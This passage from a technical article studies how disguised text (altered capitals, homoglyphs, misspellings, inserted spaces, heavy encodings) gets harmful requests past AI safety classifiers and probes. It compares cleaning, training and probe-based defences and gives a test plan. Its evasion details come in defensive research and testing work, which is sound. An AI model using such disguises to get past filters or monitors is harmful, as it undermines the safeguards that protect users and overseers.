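| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
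| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Cleaning recovered 6.9 of the roughly 9 points lost. The canonicaliser doesn't restore missing accents, because a plain "l" might have been either "l" or "ł", so the row for missing accents doesn't change.

The flip rate is steadier than macro F1 because it covers 2,600 decisions, five for each prompt. About 226 of them changed without cleaning and 79 with it. Vulgarity makes up a fifth of macro F1, although only four of the prompts are vulgar. If a classifier that wrongly flagged one prompt as vulgar caught three of those four instead of two, macro F1 would rise by 3.6 points.

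Górski and colleagues describe the test as partly a closed loop, because they wrote both the alterations and the rules that reverse them. The results show that the rules work against alterations they expected. Someone who adapted their alterations to the rules might get past them more often.

The experiment does not test altered capitals, because none of its six alterations changes them. Baszta's base model, HerBERT, is cased, and the canonicaliser has no lowercasing step, so "sTuPiD" reaches the tokeniser as written. Górski and colleagues could add lowercasing, but they would probably also have to fine-tune the model on lowercased text.

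### How cleaning creates false alarms

All 520 prompts are harmful in at least one category, so the test cannot show whether cleaning makes Baszta flag harmless messages. It could, because every rule also applies to undisguised text. For example, replacing Cyrillic look-alikes turns the Russian word "рис" ("rice") into "pиc". The first and last letters are now Latin and the middle one is still Cyrillic, so the rule has created the kind of mixed word it is meant to remove.

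Digits are just as ambiguous. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), which presents a system for finding toxic messages in game chat, uses a fixed table that turns 1 into "i", 3 into "e", 4 into "a", 5 into "s" and 7 into "t". If applied to every digit, such a table would turn "mp3" into "mpe" and "4 v 5" into "a v s". Protecting whole numbers, as Baszta does, would preserve "4 v 5" but not necessarily "mp3". People also use 1 for both "i" and "l", so the table would turn "he1p" into "heip".

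Rules that shorten repeated letters need a minimum run length, or they turn "good" into "god". In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) shortened only runs of more than three identical characters. This reduced "stupiiiiddddd" to "stupid" but left "iidiot" unchanged. A lower minimum would catch more disguised words but also damage more ordinary ones.

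The best measurement of this trade-off comes from detectors of AI-written text, where a false alarm means accusing a human writer of using AI. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared two ways of replacing homoglyphs, a hand-picked table of 47 pairs and Unicode's full list of look-alikes. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the short table 61.8%. But the full list did not restore detection, and it increased false alarms on unaltered human writing for four of the nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none.

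One possible reason is that Unicode designed its list for comparing two strings, for instance to spot a fake web address. The list also turns "m" into "rn" and both the digit 1 and capital "I" into lowercase "l", so a program that used it to rewrite messages would damage nearly every English sentence.

A short table is safer, but other cleaning steps need the same care. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, replaces homoglyphs from a selected table, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, removes accents, deletes every invisible formatting character and finally collapses spaces. Persian uses one of these invisible characters, the zero-width non-joiner, inside ordinary words, so deleting it can change correctly written Persian even though the same step is harmless in English.

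### Correcting the spelling

Fixed rules cannot reverse most misspellings, because one misspelling can come from several words. "Stupd", for example, is one letter away from both "stupid" and "stud". In *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) used the surrounding words to choose between the candidates. When a word is not in the vocabulary, their program finds the vocabulary entries that are the fewest edits away. It then picks the one whose vector best fits the vectors of up to four words on either side, giving nearer words more weight.

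Misspelling the most informative words had cut the accuracy of a simple spam filter from 98% to 72%. The program restored the right word for 78.6% of the errors in emails and 84.0% of those in toxic comments. The best of three existing spelling checkers restored 63.9% and 71.3%. One of those checkers changed "ahte groups" to "ate groups", which removed the hateful word.

If a rare surname is missing from the vocabulary, the lookup program will change it to another word, perhaps an insult. The program also doesn't check real words that are used to disguise other words. Kurita and colleagues give the example of "duck", which can stand for a swear word but is innocent in "the duck is swimming".

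Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) report a more thorough test in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. They put a word recogniser in front of several classifiers that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. For each word, the recogniser receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, but not the order of those letters. It also uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word.

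The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so it needs a rule for words it doesn't recognise. Pruthi and colleagues tried three alternatives: leaving the word unchanged, replacing it with the neutral word "a", and passing it to a second recogniser trained on a larger collection of reviews.

They then searched for the most damaging alteration of each review. The software tried every permitted way of swapping, dropping, inserting or replacing a letter inside a word until one changed the classifier's answer. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent. "Word errors" is the share of words that each corrector got wrong in a separate test, and sensitivity is explained below. A dash marks a figure that does not apply or was not reported by Pruthi and colleagues.

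| Defence | Word errors | Sensitivity | Unaltered text | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random edits | – | – | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Training on successful edits | – | – | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 11.2 | – | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
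| Recogniser with second recogniser | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The most accurate recogniser did not give the most robust classifier. Replacing unknown words with "a" produced more word errors than using a second recogniser, yet BERT's accuracy after one edit was two points higher. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with sensitivity, which measures how many different inputs an attacker can produce for the classifier:

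sensitivity = average of (distinct inputs reaching the classifier ÷ altered versions tried)

Suppose an attacker tries ten misspellings of "beautiful" and the recogniser restores eight of them. If it passes the other two through unchanged, the classifier receives three distinct inputs, and the sensitivity is 0.3. Replacing both with "a" instead reduces the distinct inputs to two and the sensitivity to 0.2, so the attacker has fewer chances of finding an input that the classifier gets wrong.

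Lowercasing works in the same way. "Running" has 128 capitalisations, and a cased tokeniser that preserves every difference turns them into 128 distinct inputs, which is a sensitivity of 1. Lowercasing reduces them to one input and the sensitivity to 1/128, or 0.8%, the lowest possible value for 128 versions. It doesn't change misspellings that are already in lower case, so their sensitivity stays at 1.

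The recogniser ignores the order of a word's inner letters, so it is guaranteed to treat "beautiful" and "beuatiful" as identical, just as lowercasing makes "RUNNING" and "running" identical. When unknown words were replaced with "a", BERT scored 88.3% on unaltered reviews and the same after one or two swaps. The recogniser's sensitivity was nevertheless 17.5% for swaps, compared with 0.8% for insertions, because a word allows only a few inner swaps and even a single output is a large share of them. Sensitivity figures can therefore be compared only for the same kind of alteration.

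The idea also explains why BERT suffered more than a simpler model. The accuracy of a classifier that replaced every unfamiliar word with one unknown token fell from 79.2% to 58.6% after one edit, well above that of unprotected BERT. Using a single token lost the misspelled word's meaning, but it also prevented the attacker from choosing among many different wrong readings.

In a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, replacing unknown words with "a" reduced BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser changed correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words unchanged kept accuracy at 89.0%. The loss could be larger for a filter that handles messages full of names and slang.

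The recovery to 75.0% probably overstates how well the recogniser would work on real abuse. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on the same four kinds of edits that they used in the attack, none of which altered capitals. In the later tests by Le and colleagues, a spelling corrector and two other cleaning steps hardly helped cased RoBERTa against disguised words collected from real comments.

### What training on altered text teaches

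The alternative is to add altered copies of the training messages and keep their labels. If a threat appears once with "running" and once with "RuNnInG", training adjusts the model to label the message the same way whether it contains the single token "running" or the sequence "Ru", "N", "n", "In", "G". Misspelled copies similarly train the model to use the tokens that misspelled words are split into.

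Training on altered text works better when there are fewer forms to learn. Each word has only one form in full capitals, so adding a fully capitalised copy of each training message covers that form for every word in the training set. "Unbelievably" has 4,096 capitalisations, and a hundred random examples would show the model at most 2.4% of them, so it has to generalise to the rest. Training doesn't guarantee that two forms of a word get the same score, so a message close to the threshold can still be classified differently when the form changes.

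Kurita and colleagues measured the effect on toxic comments from Wikipedia. They altered words with toxic associations by scrambling their letters, replacing some letters with homoglyphs or substituting similarly spelled words. They also repeated harmless phrases from each comment at its end. The table shows the results for BERT. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, can be calculated from the other two figures.

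| Training comments | Test comments | Detection rate | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 91.4% | 0.685 | 55% |
| Unaltered | Altered | 60.4% | 0.596 | 59% |
| Altered | Altered | 76.5% | 0.614 | 51% |
| Altered | Unaltered | 90.4% | 0.653 | 51% |

Training on altered comments recovered about half of the lost detection rate, a gain of 16 points, but it also made the model flag more harmless comments. Only part of the gain comes from flagging more often, because the model also became better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. Its ranking score on altered text rose from 0.901 to 0.940, where 1 is perfect.

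Kurita and colleagues also trained a separate model to restore altered words from their letters and context. Averaging its predictions with BERT's after training on altered text raised the detection rate to 79.9%. All the text was already in lower case, so the experiment did not test capitals.

These gains seem to conflict with the table from Pruthi and colleagues, in which training on random edits lowered BERT's score from 45.8% to 41.0%. The difference is probably due to the attacker. Kurita and colleagues altered each comment once without consulting the classifier, whereas Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit and needed only one to work. Le and colleagues obtained a large improvement against an attacker that searched for successful edits, but it chose from a limited set of human-written forms like those in the training data.

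Baszta allows a direct comparison of training and cleaning. Its training text contained homoglyphs, digits for letters and missing accents, and these alterations changed between 2.6% and 7.1% of its decisions. Inserted spaces changed 10.0% and repeated characters 14.6%, and neither alteration was used in training. The training seems to have helped, although the alterations may differ in difficulty. Homoglyphs still changed 5.5% of decisions after training, and cleaning reduced that to zero.

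The effect on unaltered text varied between base models. In early runs by Górski and colleagues, adding altered examples raised macro F1 on the difficult prompts from 0.601 to 0.611 for HerBERT and from 0.158 to 0.211 for a multilingual model, but lowered it from 0.282 to 0.269 for a Polish version of RoBERTa.

Developers who combine the two methods must decide whether to clean the training text too. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that doing so removed the altered examples that the model could learn from. Its final version trains on raw text and cleans only the messages it classifies. This makes sense for homoglyphs, because cleaning them produces ordinary text, which the training data also contains. But if cleaning includes lowercasing, a cased model should also be trained on lowercased text.

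### Whether cleaning hides a fragile model

Some developers object to cleaning on principle. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a trial model that reads patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and labels them critical, urgent or routine. In a test on 200 messages, capitalisation changed the label for 31.5% of them and a single typing error for 21.0%. Removing punctuation changed the label for 5.0%, and extra spaces changed none.

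The exact rates mean little, because all 200 messages came from nine source sentences. The cause is also uncertain. The training text had no typing errors and, by Bayizere's count, no capitalised messages, but the tokeniser is cased. The model's score for the critical label also never exceeded 0.55, and almost any alteration can change the answer of a model that unsure.

Bayizere declines to normalise the input because doing so "would hide the fragility" and discard information that the cased tokeniser preserves. The first reason is a sound warning about testing, since a developer who lowercases everything and then reports that capitals change no labels has not measured how unsure the model is. The second reason is weaker here, because the model can hardly have learned how capitals relate to urgency if its labelled examples did not vary in capitalisation.

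Neither point requires patients to receive unstable answers. A developer can clean the messages in use and still test the model on raw text to expose its weakness and on cleaned text to see what users will experience. Lowercasing would not completely hide KinyaMed's weakness, because the typing errors would still change labels.

Testing only raw text can mislead too. *Attacking Only Half the Data* argues that published attacks with homoglyphs and invisible characters look strong because the testers did not clean the text first, so the results reflect the missing step rather than the quality of the detector. The paper also faults tests that alter AI-written text but not human text. The alterations moved the scores of both towards "human", but those of AI-written text moved about twice as far. The equivalent for a safety classifier is to test both harmful and harmless messages, with and without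 alterations, and to run each version before and after cleaning.

Bayizere proposes a different safeguard, which the project has not built. The system would run the model on the original message and on a copy with changed capitals and no punctuation, then send the message to a person if the two labels differed. This would keep the model's sensitivity to capitals and punctuation visible, but the model would have to run twice per message and staff would have more to review. In a public filter, anyone could create work for moderators by typing in odd capitals. The check would also miss errors where the model gives both versions the same wrong label.

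## Choosing and testing a tokeniser for a safety classifier

Most developers build a safety classifier by adapting a general-purpose base model, which comes with its own tokeniser. The choice of base model therefore usually determines whether the classifier distinguishes capitals from small letters. Companies normally name the base model in the model card, a short technical description published with the model.

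### The tokenisers of current classifiers

Llama Guard 4, which labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, was made by pruning (removing parts of) Meta's language model Llama 4 Scout, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. The two models share a tokeniser, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) gives the size of the Llama 4 vocabulary as 200,000 entries.

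Google built the text classifiers in *ShieldGemma* (2024) on Gemma 2, whose tokeniser has separate entries for "running", "Running" and "RUNNING". Google's *Model Page* lists versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. ShieldGemma 2 labels images, according to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, so it doesn't replace the text classifiers.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* describes two models that OpenAI fine-tuned from its gpt-oss models to classify text under a policy written by the operator. Their tokeniser, o200k_harmony, has 201,088 entries and extends GPT-4o's cased tokeniser with tokens for marking the parts of a chat, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

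Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has the narrower task of detecting prompts that try to override a language model's instructions. Its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, names two versions of DeBERTa, Microsoft's relative of BERT, as the base models. Keras' *DebertaV3Tokenizer* lists both as models "where case is maintained", and the settings file in Microsoft's *deberta-v3-base* turns off lowercasing for another model in the family. Meta modified the tokeniser to resist inserted spaces and fragmented tokens, but the card does not mention capitals. Prompt Guard 2 is therefore probably cased, and a customer can check by comparing the tokens for two capitalisations of the same message.

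ModernBERT exists only in a cased version, so filters built on it also distinguish capitals unless their developers lowercase the input.

The base model can also give some indication of how vulnerable a filter is to altered spelling. A 2025 study found that filters' susceptibility to one kind of spelling change varied with the tokeniser family.

### Why generative models pass on a cased tokeniser

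Developers of generative models keep capitals in the vocabulary because these models have to write text as well as read it. Without capitals, a model could not write "Paris" or "NASA", and much of the code it wrote would not run.

Fine-tuning a generative model into a classifier changes its weights but normally not its vocabulary. A new, uncased tokeniser would not match the vectors the model has learned, so the developer would have to repeat much of the original training.

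Lowercasing the input is easier, but the developer should lowercase only the message. Llama Guard 4 receives each message inside a longer prompt with section headings in capitals and a list of categories such as "S1: Violent Crimes", and it writes category codes such as "S1" in its answer. Lowercasing the whole prompt would change instructions the model has learned to follow. If only the message is lowercased and the rest of the prompt stays fixed, every capitalisation of the message produces the same tokens and so the same scores. The label can still vary if the software picks the model's words partly at random.

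Lowercasing probably reduces a large model's accuracy only slightly, judging by Dillitzer and colleagues' tests. None of those tests involved moderation, so an operator would still have to measure the effect on the filter.

### The mismatch problem

If a filter misses an altered request that the language model behind it can still interpret, the model answers it. A request that neither can interpret does much less harm. On a social network, human readers take the place of the model, and they can usually read a word with odd capitals.

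Heavy disguises also make a request harder for the protected model to answer correctly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this for two disguises of the kind that had defeated earlier filters at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in plain form, but only 32.3% and 49% in the two disguised forms. Guessing would give about 25%. Somebody who gets past the filter with such a disguise may therefore receive a poor answer.

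Full capitals greatly reduce the accuracy of cased BERT but have almost no such effect on large language models. Putting a small cased filter in front of a large model is therefore risky, because full capitals may cause the filter to misclassify text without affecting the large model.

In an invented example, a filter misses 400 of 1,000 harmful requests written in altered capitals, and the protected model understands 95% of those, which makes 380 dangerous failures. A heavier disguise gets 600 of the 1,000 past the filter, but the model understands only 30% of them, which makes 180. Counting only the filter's misses would make the heavier disguise look like the bigger problem, even though it causes fewer dangerous failures.

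Using the same tokeniser for the filter and the model gives both the same tokens, but it does not remove the mismatch, because a smaller filter may have learned less about the unusual ones. Operators can also pair a filter with a model from another family. For example, Meta offers Llama Guard 4 for use with Llama 3 models as well, which have a different tokeniser.

Languages create the same problem. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 is built on a base model without multilingual training. Its ranking score, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, is 0.995 in English and 0.942 in the multilingual test. The larger version scores 0.998 and 0.995. An attack is more likely to succeed in a language that the protected model handles but the filter does not.

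### An uncased filter or a probe

One way to reduce the mismatch is to read the protected model's own internal state. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector for every token, whose values researchers call activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as its input. With a for the activations, w for learned weights and b for a learned constant, the probability of harm is

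p = σ(w·a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the value in brackets over 16 tokens at a time, so that one misleading token could not flag a whole conversation.

Researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 conversations in which human testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. They compared it with two separate classifiers that they had fine-tuned from language models. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one. When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. However, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

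The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the protected model already produces. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

The probe and an uncased filter have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Separate uncased filter | Probe in the protected model |
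|---|---|---|
| Score after a case-only change | Identical | Can change |
| Misspellings that the protected model understands | May be unreadable to the filter | The model's interpretation is available to the probe |
| Extra computation | A second model | Almost none |
| Access required | The text | The model's activations |
| Blocking before the protected model runs | Possible | Impossible |
| New version of the protected model | The filter can stay | The probe needs new training |

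The probe uses the protected model's cased tokeniser, so it may score the same message differently when the capitals change. But it also benefits from how the model processes the message. If the model treats "RuNnInG" as "running", its activations probably reflect that, although a linear probe may not detect it. The main experiments with the probe did not isolate the effect of capitals. Customers who use a model through a company's online service normally cannot access its activations, so they have to rely on a separate filter.

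It makes sense to combine a probe with a separate classifier because they make different mistakes. In Cunningham and colleagues' test, the probe agreed less closely with the larger separate classifier than the two separate classifiers did with each other, and a weighted average of the probe and the larger classifier stopped the most attacks. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which somewhat inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

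Their final system runs the probe on every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a second classifier. On a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations and the whole system flagged 0.05%. For the conversations it passes on, the final value is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

That second classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing it with an uncased filter would not make the system insensitive to capitals. If altered capitals lowered the probe's value by 2.0, the final value would fall by 1.1, even though the uncased filter's value stayed the same. If the probe's value fell below the cut-off for passing a conversation on, the uncased filter would never receive that conversation. The guarantee holds only if the uncased filter reads every message and can block one on its own. A classifier of BERT's size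 takes little enough computation to do this, but its false alarms would add to those of the rest of the system.

### How many altered messages justify an uncased filter

A cased filter may be slightly better than an uncased one on ordinary text and much worse on text with altered capitals. Which filter misses fewer harmful messages overall then depends on the share of those messages that have altered capitals. In an invented example, the cased filter misses 5% of ordinary harmful messages and 40% of those with altered capitals, while the uncased filter misses 6% of both.

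Suppose 200 of 1,000 harmful messages have altered capitals. The cased filter misses 80 of these and 40 of the other 800, for a total of 120. The uncased filter misses a total of 60.

If a is the share of altered messages, the cased filter's miss rate is 5% × (1 − a) + 40% × a, or 5% + 35% × a. This equals 6% when a is 1/35, about 2.9%. Below that share, the cased filter misses fewer messages. In general, with c for the cased filter's miss rate on ordinary text, k for its miss rate on altered text and u for the uncased filter's miss rate, the break-even share is

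a = (u − c) / (k − c)

The break-even share depends heavily on k, the cased filter's miss rate on altered text. If training on altered capitals reduced k from 40% to 15%, the break-even share would rise to 10%. If it reduced k to 8%, the share would rise to 33%. An operator therefore needs to measure k on the actual filter, because published losses on other tasks vary too much to replace that measurement.

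The share of altered messages also changes over time. If altered capitals get messages past a filter, people tell each other, and a filter that was the better choice when 1% of messages were altered may be the worse one a few months later.

A filter that misses slightly fewer harmful messages can still be the worse choice if it raises more false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 harmful messages arrive among 99,000 harmless ones. If the cased filter wrongly flags 1.0% of the harmless messages and the uncased filter 1.2%, they raise 990 and 1,188 false alarms respectively. With a fifth of the harmful messages altered, the uncased filter catches 60 more harmful messages but raises 198 more false alarms, or 3.3 for each extra catch. The uncased filter is worth using if one missed message does more harm than 3.3 false alarms.

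If the operator considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, the 198 false alarms count as much as 19.8 misses. The break-even share is then (10 + 19.8) / 350, or 8.5%, instead of 2.9%. The trade-off gets worse when harmful messages are rare. If only 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, the uncased filter catches 6 more of them but wrongly flags about 200 more harmless ones, or about 33 false alarms per additional catch.

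### A test plan

A tester can quickly check how a tokeniser handles capitals, without running the classifier, by writing each message in several capitalisations and comparing the tokens. For an uncased filter, any difference in English text is a software fault. The test messages should include words such as "Straße" and "İstanbul" if the filter will receive German or Turkish. This check covers only the tokeniser, so the tester should also send some messages in different capitalisations through the whole system, in case another component uses the original capitals.

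The main test for a cased filter uses pairs of texts that differ only in capitals. Full capitals, lower case, initial capitals and mixed capitals need separate results, since a filter can handle one well and another badly. The pairs should include both harmful messages and harmless ones, including headlines, congratulations and product names such as "iPhone".

The tester should set the threshold on unaltered text and keep it fixed for all versions of the text. A general ranking score doesn't show how many attacks a classifier catches at a given threshold. Prompt Guard 1 had a high English ranking score of 0.987, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 21.2% of attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model, with a score of 0.998, caught 97.5%. Meta attributes this gain to a new training objective and gives no separate figure for the modified tokeniser.

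A test should measure the flip rate separately in each direction because the remedy depends on the direction. Suppose putting 1,000 messages in capitals changes 97 labels. If 90 of those change from "harmful" to "acceptable", capitals are lowering the scores generally, and a lower threshold may recover many of the lost detections. If about half change in each direction, no threshold will help much, and the filter needs lowercasing or more training.

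For a classifier with several labels, the flip rate needs a stated unit, either labels or texts. If each of five labels has an independent 2% chance of changing, the flip rate is 2% per label, but 9.6% of texts have at least one changed label. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* similarly measures accuracy per text, counting a text as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every policy supplied.

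Generative classifiers also need a control test in which the tester submits the same text twice. If 3% of labels change between identical runs and 5% change when the tester alters the capitals, the altered capitals can't have caused all of the 5%. This matters most for models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

The tester should report the worst result for each message as well as the average over all variants, because an evader needs only one version to get through. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful messages in each of four capitalisations, so its average is 90%. The share of messages it catches in all four versions is also 90% if it misses the same messages every time, but only 60% if it misses different ones each time. Adding variants can lower this worst-case figure but cannot raise it, so two filters are comparable only if the tester used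 the same variants for both.

Spelling tests should keep the capitals unchanged and use one kind of alteration at a time, such as missing letters, swapped letters, inserted spaces or homoglyphs. A further set can combine altered spelling with altered capitals. An uncased filter should give these combined versions exactly the same scores as the versions with only the spelling altered, so comparing the two is another simple check of the software. If the system cleans its input, testers should run each test on both the raw and the cleaned text.

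Long messages are worth testing separately. Prompt Guard 2 accepts up to 512 tokens, and Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning each one. With a cased tokeniser, capitals can change the number of tokens and so move the boundaries between segments. The tester can place the same harmful sentence at different positions in a long text, in ordinary and in full capitals, to check whether the classifier misses it when a boundary splits it. Overlapping the segments reduces this risk.

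Small test sets give false confidence. If none of 300 pairs changes its label, the true flip rate could still be about 1%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Measuring false alarms takes an even larger test set. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages would flag about one message in a test set of 1,000, too few to show whether capitals have doubled the rate.

Finally, if the filter protects a language model, the tester should run the altered requests that the filter missed through that model in a closed test environment. The share that the model still interprets correctly is a direct measure of the mismatch between the filter and the model.

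### Recommendations by kind of text

An uncased filter is the best default for short abusive posts, because evaders can try many capitalisations of the same post and there is little evidence that capitals help to detect abuse. A developer who prefers a recent cased encoder can fine-tune it on lowercased text and lowercase every incoming post. Either way, the filter needs protection against altered spelling. Without capitals, it may also confuse "Poles" with "poles", so the test set should include posts about nationalities.

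A filter for program code should keep capitals, because they distinguish names and mark where one word ends and the next begins. In lower case, the function name "expertsExchange" becomes "expertsexchange", and a tokeniser or word list may find "sex" in it. GPT-4o's splitting rule, described in *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026), avoids this by dividing the original name into "experts" and "Exchange". Other rules, including a multilingual one in *TokEval* (2026), ignore capitals inside a name, so a developer who trains a new tokeniser for code should check its splitting rule. An uncased filter can process a program's comments and quoted text separately, because they are ordinary language.

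Filters that look for names, for instance to stop people posting private details, benefit from capitals only where writers use them properly. A cased model is reasonable for edited documents. In chat, people often type names in lower case, so an uncased model, or a cased one trained on plenty of lower-case examples, is safer, as the tests on clinical notes suggest.

No single lowercasing rule is right for every language, and stripping accents merges unrelated words. For a classifier that covers many languages, a cased multilingual model with altered capitals in its training data is usually the better starting point. Many of the tokenisers in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) use either no normalisation or only NFC, which preserves capitals and accents. An operator with a few main languages can instead identify the language first and apply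 its own lowercasing rules. Results should be reported separately for each language, because a good average can hide poor performance in one language. Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages but optimised Llama Guard 4 for English, and it leaves developers to test other languages.

Chinese, Arabic and Hindi are written without capitals, so lowercasing doesn't change them, but uncased BERT also strips accents, which can change words. This deletes some Hindi vowel signs because they are in the same Unicode category as accents, so "कुल" ("total") becomes "कल" ("yesterday" or "tomorrow"). The developer should switch accent stripping off and choose a tokeniser by how well it covers the script and handles typical typing errors. Messages in these languages often also contain English words, which can be capitalised in any way.
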